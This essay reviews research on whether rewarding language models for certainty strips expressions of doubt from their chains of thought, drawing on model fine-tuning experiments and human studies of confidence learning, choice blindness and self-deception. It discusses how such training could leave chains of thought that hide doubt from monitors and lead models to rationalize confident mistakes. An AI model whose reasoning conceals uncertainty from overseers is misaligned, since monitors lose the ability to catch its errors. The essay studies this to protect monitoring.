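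Training with majority voting for 600 steps was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to collapse with 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, the model stayed much closer to its starting point than with 512.

One version of this experiment used 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After about 100 steps of training, its attempts at these problems had largely converged on wrong answers, but its scores on other problems still improved. The training was safe by the usual measures, but it could be the worst case for a monitor, because benchmark scores would not show whether the model's chains of thought still expressed any doubt about those wrong answers.

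### What happens to accuracy when doubt disappears

Two related papers look more directly at the loss of "epistemic verbalization", their term for a model putting its uncertainty into words. Neither uses intrinsic rewards, so they can show how this loss affects a model's reasoning, but not whether certainty rewards cause it.

The first paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), argues that a model can go wrong without visibly contradicting itself. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, so nothing prompts a correction. Writing "Wait, is that correct?" can lead the model to check again, because every later token depends on the text so far.

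To test this, the researchers cut off failed attempts by two base models at different points and had the models continue. In some cases they first inserted a sentence of doubt that didn't say what was wrong. With that sentence, the models went on to reach the right answer in about 15% of failed attempts. Some attempts also recovered without the added sentence, but almost none did when 90% of the original attempt remained. The added doubt therefore did more than give the model another try. But the experiment used only failed attempts, so it couldn't show whether the same sentence might lead a model to abandon a right answer, which would reduce the net benefit.

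Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned each of five models on 800 of its own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express uncertainty. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 80.0% to 43.3% and the 7B version from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three models also got worse, but they had solved only four or five of the 30 problems before, so their results are less reliable. Every training example ended in a correct answer, so selecting for correctness doesn't protect a model from learning a harmful style.

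Training models to express more doubt doesn't always improve them. Fine-tuning on another 800 solutions full of expressions such as "wait" improved some models by a factor of up to 2.6 and made others considerably worse. The models that improved were those that had already given such words a reasonable probability.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that can unintentionally remove expressed doubt. In self-distillation, one copy of a model sees the solution to a problem and another does not. Training makes the second copy's next-token predictions more like those of the first. The copy with the solution has little reason to express doubt, so the other learns its confident manner without the information that justified it.

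This resembles the worry about certainty rewards, and the effects on accuracy were large. After fine-tuning on 800 solutions that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written with the answer in view, the model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 solutions written without help lowered it only to 51.0%, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the main cause. The solutions written with the answer in view were also much shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens rather than 12,000, so the drop may have come from learning to reason briefly as well as from learning to sound sure.

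A further experiment comes closer to isolating doubt. Kim and colleagues trained the 7B model with an answer key but changed the advantage of every token that expressed one of ten markers of uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check":

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,-0.5).$$

Training therefore discouraged these words even in correct attempts. The model's outputs became shorter and its scores fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that suppressing doubt can itself reduce accuracy. Some of the effect could come from penalizing any common words. Penalizing equally common neutral words would show how much.

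Training with an ordinary answer key had no consistent effect on expressed doubt. Uncertainty markers increased slightly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and rapidly in Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning switched off. With extended reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B used fewer markers after training and stayed about as accurate, so some of the lost markers may have been unnecessary. An external reward can therefore also remove expressions of doubt.

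Whether doubt is useful also depends on how varied the problems are. On a chemistry dataset with six main types of problem, self-distillation made answers shorter and more accurate. On sets of up to 128 mathematics problems, it quickly produced high scores on the training problems and cut answer length by a factor of up to eight, but the models trained on the fewest problems did worst on new ones. This result suggests the finding by He et al. that small datasets are safe under majority voting doesn't extend to every method that makes a model more confident.

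### Doubt on right answers and doubt on wrong answers

The number of times a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of its honesty, partly because shorter outputs contain fewer of almost all words. In the self-distillation study, Kim and colleagues compared chains of thought written with and without the solution in view, before any training. When the model could see the solution, the average number of uncertainty markers fell by 95%, from 182.5 to 8.8. Length also fell, from 13,054 tokens to 1,873, so the number of markers per thousand tokens fell by about two thirds, from 14.0 to 4.7. In this case the loss of doubt was also justified, because accuracy rose from 30% to 98%.

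Word lists miss some doubt too. When Kim and colleagues prevented models from using the usual markers, the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. A certainty reward could have the same effect. If it did, a falling count of those markers would reflect a change in vocabulary.

The more important problem is that a total doesn't distinguish doubt about right answers from doubt about wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 of them wrong, both before and after training. The figures below are invented:

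| | Wrong answers with doubt | Right answers with doubt | Chance that an answer with doubt is wrong | Chance that an answer without doubt is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 57% | 33% |
| After training, case A | 38 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 90% | 21% |
| After training, case B | 21 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50% | 50% |

In both cases, the number of answers with doubt falls from 70 to 42. In case A, training has removed needless hesitation, and a monitor can rely on doubt far more than before. In case B, the monitor can no longer learn anything from doubt. The usefulness of doubt therefore depends on how often the model expresses it on questions it gets wrong, compared with questions it gets right.

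Much of the doubt in current reasoning traces may be needless. In the first of their two papers, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the corrections that four reasoning models made without any visible error to prompt them. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections came when the reasoning had gone wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Even such doubt can be informative, depending on how often the reasoning is wrong at the points where a model might stop to reconsider. If it is wrong at 10% of them, doubt that is justified 24% of the time more than doubles the chance of finding an error, but if it is wrong at 24% of them, the doubt is no better than chance. Training could remove three quarters of these doubts and make errors easier for a monitor to find, provided that it removed the unjustified ones.

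None of the three studies of intrinsic rewards reports this comparison in its main results. Zhang and colleagues give word frequencies for all answers together, Jin and colleagues do the same for reasoning words, and He and colleagues measure accuracy, agreement, entropy and length. These results also don't include a test of faithfulness, such as whether a model mentions a hint that decided its answer. The experiments therefore don't directly show whether intrinsic rewards make chains of thought less honest or leave their honesty intact.

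The closest measurement is of token probabilities. Jin and colleagues compared the model's certainty in right and wrong programs after 105 training steps. Training on certainty had raised it for both, and certainty distinguished right programs from wrong ones less well than after training with test cases. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500 after Intuitor training. The programming result is what case B would look like in token probabilities. But a model can become more certain of its next token while writing "I am not sure", so researchers still need to make the same comparison for doubt expressed in words.

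## Do brains learn from their own confidence?

Certainty rewards may have a counterpart in the brain. People improve at some tasks even when nobody tells them whether they were right, and some neuroscientists think they learn partly from how sure they felt. Defenders of certainty rewards could cite this as a case in which learning from confidence works. Critics could ask whether it also makes people surer of their mistakes.

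### From reward errors to confidence errors

In the standard model of learning from rewards, learning depends on the gap between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. This gap is the reward prediction error. If $V$ is the expected reward, $r$ the actual one and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

$$\delta=r-V,\qquad V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,\delta.$$

Someone who expects 2 euros and gets 5 has an error of +3. With a learning rate of 0.5, they expect 3.50 next time, so another 5 euros produces an error of +1.50. Neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine behave much like this error signal, becoming more active when a reward is better than expected and less active when it is worse.

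A confidence prediction error replaces the reward with the person's confidence in a decision, $c$, and the expected reward with a running average of past confidence, $\bar c$:

$$\delta_c=c-\bar c,\qquad \bar c\leftarrow\bar c+\alpha_c\,\delta_c.$$

Suppose a person's confidence has averaged 0.50 and they are 0.80 sure of their next decision. The error is +0.30. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback*, Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues (2016) estimated a median $\alpha_c$ of 0.533 for their participants, which would raise the average to 0.66. If confidence then stays at 0.80, the next three errors are 0.14, 0.07 and 0.03, so confidence reinforces a decision only while it is higher than usual.

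### Learning to see without feedback

Guggenmos and colleagues analysed data from 29 women who judged the tilt of a faint striped patch in visual noise. The patch appeared for a tenth of a second, tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a vertical or horizontal axis. The participants rated their confidence and then chose a direction, and they got no feedback on whether they were right. They did 432 trials in a brain scanner. In half of these, a program adjusted the contrast of the patch to keep accuracy near 80%.

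The contrast participants needed fell from 8.64% in the first run to 7.68% in the last. In separate tests, they had improved on the axis they had practised but not on the other, and part of this advantage remained ten weeks later. Their accuracy was close to chance when their confidence was low and rose steadily as confidence increased.

The researchers' model has two detectors, one for each direction of tilt, and each detector connects to two decision units. After each choice, the connections to the chosen unit change by

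$$\Delta w_{i}=\alpha_w\,\delta_c\,E_i\,A_{\text{choice}},$$

where $E_i$ is the response of detector $i$, $A_{\text{choice}}$ is the activity of the chosen unit and $\alpha_w$ is another learning rate. Suppose the patch tilts clockwise on two trials and the participant answers "clockwise" both times. The patch is clear on the first trial, with detector responses of 0.9 (clockwise) and 0.3 (anticlockwise). On the second it is murky, with responses of 0.6 and 0.5. Leaving out $\alpha_w$ and setting $A_{\text{choice}}$ to 1 gives these changes:

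| | Clear trial | Murky trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.40 | |
| Confidence prediction error | +0.30 | −0.26 | |
| Change in connection from clockwise detector | +0.27 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Change in connection from anticlockwise detector | +0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 |

The useful connection grows stronger and the misleading one weaker, even though nobody supplies the answer. The models the researchers fitted to their participants changed in the same way over the session.

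The rule works because the useful connections are already stronger. If the connections to the wrong answers started out stronger, a clear clockwise patch would produce a confident "anticlockwise" answer, and the rule would strengthen the wrong connection. This is the same sharpening that He and colleagues found in models that train on majority votes.

Something similar may happen in ordinary learning. Bröker, Holt and colleagues, in *Demystifying unsupervised learning* (2024), argue that people without feedback reinforce their own predictions, which helps when the predictions are mostly right and does harm or has no effect when they are mostly wrong. For example, someone who tells sheep from goats by their wool will become surer that a woolly goat is a sheep. Consistent with this, Bröker, Love and Dayan, in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning* (2022), found that practice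 without feedback could help or harm people learning categories, depending on whether it fitted what they already knew.

### The signal in the scanner

Guggenmos and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. When the patch appeared, activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to rewards, rose with the confidence prediction error. The effect was weaker in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain with many dopamine neurons. At the start of each trial, before the patch appeared, activity in the striatum also tracked expected confidence, much as it tracks expected money in other experiments. The link to the prediction error remained after the researchers accounted for the strength of the tilted pattern in the image, so clearer images alone don't explain it.

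Participants with a stronger signal in the left ventral striatum tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.40, which would account for about 16% of the variation in improvement. On the right side, the correlation was 0.27 and not significant, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Attention could also have strengthened both the signal and the learning.

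Because more confident answers were also more often right, the signal may have followed accuracy rather than confidence. Guggenmos et al. leave this open and suggest changing the brightness of the images to separate the two. This matters for the comparison with certainty rewards, because the signal would reinforce confident mistakes only if it also rises with misplaced confidence.

### Surer choices without feedback, but not better ones

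Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues (2022), in *The value of confidence*, looked for the same kind of learning in choices about money. They analysed data from 64 people, who each completed 11 blocks of 27 trials. In each block, participants learned how much five new symbols were worth by repeatedly choosing between two of them and rating their confidence. At first, a virtual scratch card showed the reward for each choice. In nine of the blocks, the cards then stayed covered for 5, 10 or 15 trials before feedback returned. The hidden rewards still counted towards the payment.

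While the cards were covered, accuracy did not change but confidence rose. People also tended to repeat their earlier choice when a pair reappeared, but this effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.064). The share of participants who were perfectly consistent rose from 19% at a pair's second appearance to 64% at its third. This rise is weak evidence of growing consistency because five symbols make ten pairs, so few pairs can appear three times in 15 trials, and it is easier to be perfectly consistent over a handful of choices.

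The rise in confidence was small. Participants rated their confidence from 0 for guessing to 10 for certainty. Since guessing between two symbols is right half the time, one can read a rating of 6 as 80% confidence. On that reading, participants were about 66% confident and 63% accurate in the first phase, and 80% confident and 77% accurate in the last. In the last phase, confidence was about 1.5 percentage points higher in blocks that had included covered cards than in blocks without them, a difference that is significant only on a one-tailed test. So people may have become slightly more overconfident, but hardly enough to call it a false belief.

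To explain the choices, the researchers compared six models of what happens without feedback:

- The values of the symbols stay the same.
- The chosen symbol loses value.
- The chosen symbol gains a fixed amount.
- People repeat earlier choices out of habit, and values don't change.
- The chosen symbol's value changes with a confidence prediction error, and each symbol has its own average confidence.
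- The same happens, but all symbols share one average.

The last model fitted best. It changes the value of the chosen symbol by

$$V\leftarrow V+\gamma\,(c-\bar c),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly confidence affects value. Suppose a participant thinks a symbol is worth 20 euros and chooses it with a confidence of 0.8, when the average has been 0.6. With the mean fitted $\gamma$ of 8.31, its value rises to 21.66 euros, although the participant has seen no new coins.

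The participants' own ratings gave little support for such changes. Higher-value symbols did not gain significantly in rated value over the covered phase. Ratings near the top of the scale had little room to rise, and an exploratory analysis found a stronger effect after longer phases without feedback. The winning model also predicts a slight improvement in accuracy that did not occur. The habit model correctly predicts flat accuracy but does not predict the rise in confidence. Ptasczynski et al. acknowledge that the behavioural effects are subtle and could be false positives.

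In their model, people who adjusted their values more after seeing rewards also adjusted them more after confidence errors, with a correlation of 0.52. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the experiment included no brain measurements.

### When explicit feedback is also available

People who know that reliable feedback is coming might wait for it instead of learning from their confidence. Balsdon, Pisauro and Philiastides (2024), in *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals*, tested this by mixing trials with and without feedback. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that include the striatum. The 23 participants in the analysis judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and could bet on their answer to double the points at stake. On half of the 300 trials, they then saw how many points they had won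 or lost. On the rest, they saw question marks and had to estimate the result.

The task was harder by the last block, when about ten percentage points fewer dots moved together, but performance didn't fall significantly. When the same direction came up on the next trial, participants were more likely to repeat an answer that had won points. After trials with question marks, they were more likely to repeat an answer they had bet on. A model that learned from confidence on every trial described their behaviour better than models that used confidence only on trials without feedback or not at all.

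The researchers recorded electrical activity with EEG during the brain scans and trained a classifier to predict from it whether a participant would bet. They used the classifier's output as a graded measure of confidence and compared it with the scans. When question marks appeared, this measure correlated with activity in the dorsal, or upper, striatum. The measure of actual points correlated most strongly with activity in the ventral striatum. These were separate clusters that passed a statistical threshold, but that doesn't show that each region responds to only one kind of feedback. The dorsal cluster disappeared when the researchers compared trials with and without a bet instead of using the graded measure.

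This places the signal from confidence in a different part of the striatum than Guggenmos and colleagues did. The difference may come from the experiments' designs, because only Balsdon et al.'s had a separate stage at which participants considered the outcome. It also asked them to estimate their points at that stage, so it can't show that they would have used their confidence this way unprompted.

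Balsdon and colleagues suggest that the two signals come together in the external globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results and describe the effect as small.

### From a signal to a lesson

Brain scans can show that activity follows confidence, but not that the activity causes learning. Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) tested both in mice in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*. The mice turned a wheel to report where a striped pattern had appeared and got water for right answers. Before the outcome, the activity of dopamine neurons matched the mouse's confidence multiplied by the size of the reward it had learned to expect. But when the researchers used light to alter the neurons' activity at that point, learning didn't change. It changed only when they altered the activity after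 the outcome.

Confidence also affected learning in the opposite way from a certainty reward. In Lak et al.'s model, the expected reward is the confidence $p$ times the learned value $V$, so the prediction error for a reward $r$ is $\delta=r-pV$. If $r$ and $V$ are both 1, the error is 0.05 for a right answer given with 95% confidence and 0.45 for one given with 55% confidence, so the mouse learned less from a success when it was more confident. Its behaviour fitted the model, as it favoured the side it had just chosen after a difficult success but not after an easy one. Confidence can therefore serve as a prediction to compare with the outcome when there is outside feedback, whereas in the experiments without feedback it takes the place of the outcome.

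*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* (2020) calls even the link between dopamine and confidence controversial, because simpler measures, such as the difficulty of the decision, could account for the same activity.

The human experiments make it plausible that a brain can use confidence as a teaching signal, but they don't show that confidence rewards verbal reasoning. Participants reported a tilt, a preferred symbol or a direction of motion, and never gave reasons. Claims about self-deception and confabulation need other kinds of evidence.

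Ptasczynski and colleagues point to a possible test to distinguish their account from rationalization. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people justify a choice by coming to value what they chose more highly. A difficult choice needs more justification, so this increase in value should be largest when confidence is low. If confidence itself is the reward, the increase should be largest when confidence is high.

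### How the signal differs from a certainty reward

A confidence prediction error fades as a person gets used to being sure. GRPO also subtracts an average, but it then divides by the standard deviation. The table compares the two calculations for a pair of decisions or attempts:

| Confidence | Difference from the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 and 0.500 | +0.200 and −0.200 | +1 and −1 |
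| 0.701 and 0.699 | +0.001 and −0.001 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.700 and 0.700 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

As the gap narrows, the brain's signal would shrink, while GRPO keeps rewarding the surer attempt at full strength until the two are exactly equal.

The fading happens if each kind of decision has its own expected level of confidence, but in Ptasczynski et al.'s best model all the symbols share one. If a person is always 0.9 sure when choosing one symbol and 0.5 sure when choosing another, and chooses them equally often, the shared expectation settles at 0.7. The first symbol then keeps gaining value and the second keeps losing it. In that respect, the model is closer to group-relative scoring than the simple equation suggests.

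The two signals also reinforce different things. The experiments measured confidence in a single decision, whereas self-certainty depends on how predictable the whole text is, so nothing the participants did corresponds to padding an answer with predictable sentences. The longest phase without feedback in Ptasczynski et al. was only 15 trials, while certainty rewards often improved models at first and harmed them mostly after dozens or hundreds of updates.

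## Does reward for comfortable thoughts produce self-deception in people?

The worry about rationalization, when applied to people, combines two claims. The first is that people sincerely give false reasons for what they do, and experiments support this fairly well. The second is that they do so because the false account feels better than the true one. This is harder to test, and much of the case for it is theoretical.

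### False reasons, sincerely given

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Each hemisphere sees the opposite side of the visual field, and the left usually controls speech. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could therefore show one hemisphere something that the other apparently could not see. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a famous case in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. His right hand pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which matched the snow. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* describes a test in which a patient's right hemisphere read the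 command "stand up". He stood and explained that he had needed to stretch.

These patients seem to have believed their explanations, but there is no sign that comfort played a role. The speaking hemisphere had no access to the real reason, so it produced a plausible one.

Researchers now dispute how little the speaking hemisphere knew. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in their review, *Split-Brain*, that patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field. A patient who reported seeing "nothing" on the left may have meant that he couldn't identify what was there. The two hemispheres may also exchange information through deeper connections that surgery spares, or through small movements of the eyes and face. There are few patients, and surgeons did not cut the same fibres in all of them. The explanation about stretching was still false, but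 the patient may have had some inkling of the command.

Split-brain patients may also be a poor guide to everyone else. *Reason and less* compares them with people who prefer the more attractive of two equally qualified job candidates and then cite that candidate's qualifications as the reason. It suggests that the two cases may be more different than alike.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, studied false reasons in people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then passed them the chosen photograph, and for some pairs they explained their choice while looking at it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to pass them the face they had rejected.

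Participants objected immediately to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting those they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have been the reason for the choice. Others described the face originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph. Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found the explanations of swapped choices just as detailed, emotional and certain as those of real ones.

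### Did they really not notice?

Detection rates vary widely with the method. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of adolescents reported a swap immediately, but more than half did afterwards.

That difference suggests that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested it more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. Their 64 participants chose between pictures on a computer, and the program swapped eight of 30 choices. Afterward, the researchers told participants that some choices had been swapped and asked them to identify which ones.

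| Pictures | Participants | Swaps reported immediately | Unreported swaps identified later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 41 | 56% | 83% |
| Black-and-white faces | 23 | 60% | 29% |

Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. But the two experiments' results differ greatly, and the lower percentage, 29%, comes from the faces, which are closer to the original experiment. Poor memory partly explains that low percentage, since participants later identified only 53% of the face swaps they *had* reported. They also wrongly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If they remembered the swaps they noticed equally well whether or not they reported them, correcting for both figures gives (29 − 9)/(53 − 9), so they had noticed a little under half of the unreported face swaps. The true share could be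 higher, because saying something aloud probably makes it easier to remember.

Other evidence doesn't depend on this memory test. Before the researchers revealed anything, 30 of the 41 people who saw colour photographs mentioned that their choices had changed. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they did not report. With faces, this happened even for swaps they neither reported nor identified later. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or their brains may have registered the mismatch without their being aware of it.

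Brain scans are ambiguous in the same way. Grassi et al. cite an fMRI study in which swaps activated regions associated with error monitoring and surprise, including the anterior cingulate cortex, but these regions respond to many things. If a region were active on 80% of trials when people noticed a swap and on 50% when they didn't, and both kinds of trial were equally common, seeing activity would raise the chance that someone had noticed from 50% to only 62%. Similarly, in scans of motivated reasoning, a reward region might become active when someone dismisses an unwelcome fact, but that alone wouldn't show that relief had rewarded the dismissal.

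Grassi et al.'s results also suggest that some of the false reasons may not have been sincere. Ten people who saw colour photographs reported no swaps during the experiment, and eight of them said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Most of the ten thought the swaps were part of the experiment. If they knew that they had chosen the other picture, they were playing along, not confabulating. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to a card trick performed in person, where people have little reason to doubt the photograph in their hand. Choice blindness probably produces some sincere false reasons, but fewer than the 2005 detection rates suggest. It also doesn't show that reward produces them, because nobody rewarded the participants for a comforting explanation.

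### Believing a score one cheated to get

In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) studied a belief people would like to hold, that they are good at something. They gave 71 people four ten-question general-knowledge quizzes and paid 25 cents for each right answer. One group's first quiz had the answers printed at the bottom, with the instruction that checking them was fine "but please do your own work". Before each later quiz, participants looked at the questions, could see there was no answer key, and predicted their score.

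| Quiz | Answer-key group: predicted | Answer-key group: scored | Control group: predicted | Control group: scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.89 | – | 4.51 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 4.94 | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.72 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 4.77 |
| 4 | 5.53 | 5.11 | 5.03 | 4.86 |

On the second quiz, the answer-key group expected 1.34 more right answers than it got. The gap shrank to 0.66 on the third quiz and 0.42 on the fourth, about the same as the control group's gap on the second. So people had largely corrected their inflated belief after seeing two scores earned without the answer key. A second study, with 148 people, brought the answer key back for the third quiz. Chance and colleagues concluded from it that the earlier correction had not protected participants from deceiving themselves again.

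The inflated predictions could come from an honest mistake rather than a wish to feel clever. One question asked for the only mammal that truly flies, and someone who reads it with the answer in view may sincerely believe they would have thought of a bat. The better evidence for a motive is that people in the answer-key group who scored higher on a questionnaire about self-flattering beliefs overpredicted more on the second quiz, with a correlation of 0.40. A scale of how much people try to impress others showed no such link. But the group had only 36 people. The analysis also tests the gap between predicted and actual scores separately in each group, which doesn't establish that the gaps differ, even if one is significant and the other isn't.

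Chance and three colleagues introduced this method in 2011. In one of their experiments, participants lost money for inaccurate predictions and still predicted too high, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to look consistent. The finding closest to the reward hypothesis is that "factors that reinforce the benefits of cheating enhance self-deception", according to the abstract reproduced in *Can deceiving others increase self-deception?* National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* explains that people know they sometimes cheat but don't foresee that they will believe the result.

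Independent replication of the quiz experiments would be especially valuable because two of the four researchers, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, co-wrote another paper on dishonesty that *PNAS* retracted in 2021 over fabricated data. The retraction did not concern those experiments.

### How a brain could learn not to check

In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposes a mechanism by which comfort could shape belief. A person mauled in lion country should learn, through ordinary reinforcement learning, to stop planning trips there. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so a visual system that learned from pleasure and pain in the same way would learn not to recognize lions. Alexander infers that some parts of the brain learn from how things feel, while others are protected from this kind of learning.

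Some actions are also ways of finding something out, such as turning to check a yellowish blur or opening a budgeting program when you suspect your taxes are late. If even a small part of that process learns from how things feel, it can learn to avoid looking. Alexander thinks motivated reasoning happens when judgments about politics or a marriage depend partly on circuits that learn this way.

Readers objected that the visual system needs no protection, because being eaten is far worse than seeing a lion, so a learner that maximizes total reward would learn to see lions. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander replies with the example of a man who checks the price of his Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor, and nothing later punishes him for misreading an arrow. Yet he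 doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Alexander concedes that there are other explanations. For example, changing how he sees the arrow's colour might damage the rest of his vision.

Another reader argued that people also avoid looking at a threat when they can put off the consequences. They can ignore a tax problem for years, whereas ignoring a lion doesn't delay its attack.

In the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's more detailed version of the theory, the brain constantly judges whether thoughts are good or bad, keeping and developing the good ones and dropping the bad. Someone working out how to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind, and its appeal keeps them searching. Someone looking for reasons why their own design might fail has to keep the failure in mind. That makes the search unpleasant, so they tend to stop early or never begin.

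People can learn to avoid doubt in the same way. They know from experience that taking a good counterargument seriously can change their minds. If giving up a cherished belief would be painful, even reading the argument becomes unattractive. They can protect the belief without deciding to, because each step towards doubting it feels slightly worse than doing something else.

But wishful thinking has limits. People don't keep opening an empty wallet expecting to find cash. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain learns its model of the world by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors, however unwelcome. Wanting money doesn't change what the wallet contains, but desire can still influence beliefs indirectly by affecting where people look, what they read and whom they talk to, and so which evidence the model learns from.

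On this view, motivated reasoning should be weak where mistakes have quick, personal consequences. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet if they were wrong. It should be stronger in politics, where a voter can be wrong for decades without suffering directly for it. The quiz results fit this fairly well, because people's inflated predictions shrank as they received honest scores. But Alexander and Byrnes support their theory mainly with everyday examples. To test the theory, an experiment would need to vary how pleasant a belief is while keeping the evidence for it the same.

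Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a mathematical model in which a belief is an unconscious decision. The brain first estimates the probability of each hypothesis from the evidence, then weighs what it would gain by accepting it:

$$V(A)=\sum_H V(A,H)\,P(H\mid O),$$

where $O$ is the evidence and $V(A,H)$ is the value of accepting $A$ when $H$ is true. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest value. In Rigoli's example, climate change has a probability of 20%, and accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, for an expected value of 3.6. If the expected value of believing it a hoax is 2, the person believes in climate change, although their own estimate makes it unlikely.

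A simpler case shows how comfort and accuracy compete. Let a correct belief be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let one of two beliefs carry a bonus $c$ for being comfortable. The person accepts the comfortable belief when $p+c>1-p$, or

$$p>\frac{1-c}{2}.$$

With no bonus, a person adopts the belief only if its probability is above 50%. A bonus of 0.4 lowers that threshold to 30%, and with a bonus above 1 the evidence no longer matters. Rigoli aims to clarify the theory and notes that researchers still disagree about how much, if at all, motivation affects belief.

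### Rationalization without comfort

Some people hold beliefs that make them miserable. Othello convinces himself that his wife is unfaithful, though he desperately wants it not to be true. The theory that people keep pleasant thoughts and drop unpleasant ones can't explain this by itself. Byrnes adds a second mechanism, in which anxiety involuntarily holds attention on a threat, much as an itch does, so the thought keeps coming back however bad it feels.

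People can also rationalize without a wish or fear motivating them. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes reasoning as a network in which facts, beliefs and feelings support or oppose one another. The mind reaches a conclusion by adjusting the whole network until its parts fit together. Evidence supports a conclusion, and the emerging conclusion in turn changes how strong the evidence seems. A detective who starts to think a suspect is guilty may find the eyewitness more reliable and the alibi weaker, though she has learned nothing new about either.

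Simon and Read consider this process normal and usually helpful, because people have to reach conclusions from messy evidence. It goes wrong when something irrelevant or given too much weight, such as a wish, a stereotype or an early mistake, dominates the network. If they are right, people generally fit evidence to a conclusion when they make judgments, and reward for comfort is one of several influences. Their account is also closer than Alexander's to the worry about rewarding models for coherent reasoning, because it concerns how well beliefs fit together, not how pleasant they are.

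The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argue that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own false claims show fewer signs of lying and so are better at persuading others. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* tested this outside the laboratory. Observers overrated people who overestimated their own ability at a task and underrated people who underestimated it. This fits the theory, but being overrated by others could also lead people to overrate themselves.

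Alexander regards this theory as compatible with his own, because it explains why self-deception might be useful, while reinforcement explains how a brain could do it. He adds that a separate system for spinning the facts would be hard to encode in the human genome, which has only about 20,000 genes, whereas the brain already has reinforcement learning. But the two explanations have different implications for AI. If persuasion drives self-deception, the nearest parallel in training is a reward for convincing a human or model judge. That reward is external, so the persuasion theory gives no special reason to worry about intrinsic rewards for certainty.

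Philosophers also disagree about whether self-deception requires an intention. Some argue that deceiving oneself must be deliberate at some level, as deceiving someone else is. Others, including Alfred Mele, think a desire can bias how people handle evidence without their intending it. Those who think intention is required ask why desire distorts belief only some of the time. A driver who notices that his brakes feel soft wants them to be fine, but he stops to check. Byrnes's theory suggests an explanation that doesn't require intention: the driver will soon find out if he is wrong, and he could die. If self-deception can happen without an intention, a language model's lack of intention doesn't rule out something similar in the model.

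### What carries over to a model trained on certainty

Byrnes expects any capable AI that directs its own thinking to show some motivated reasoning. He thought GPT-4 did not direct its thinking in this way. It is less clear whether reasoning models do, because reinforcement learning changes which thoughts they write down.

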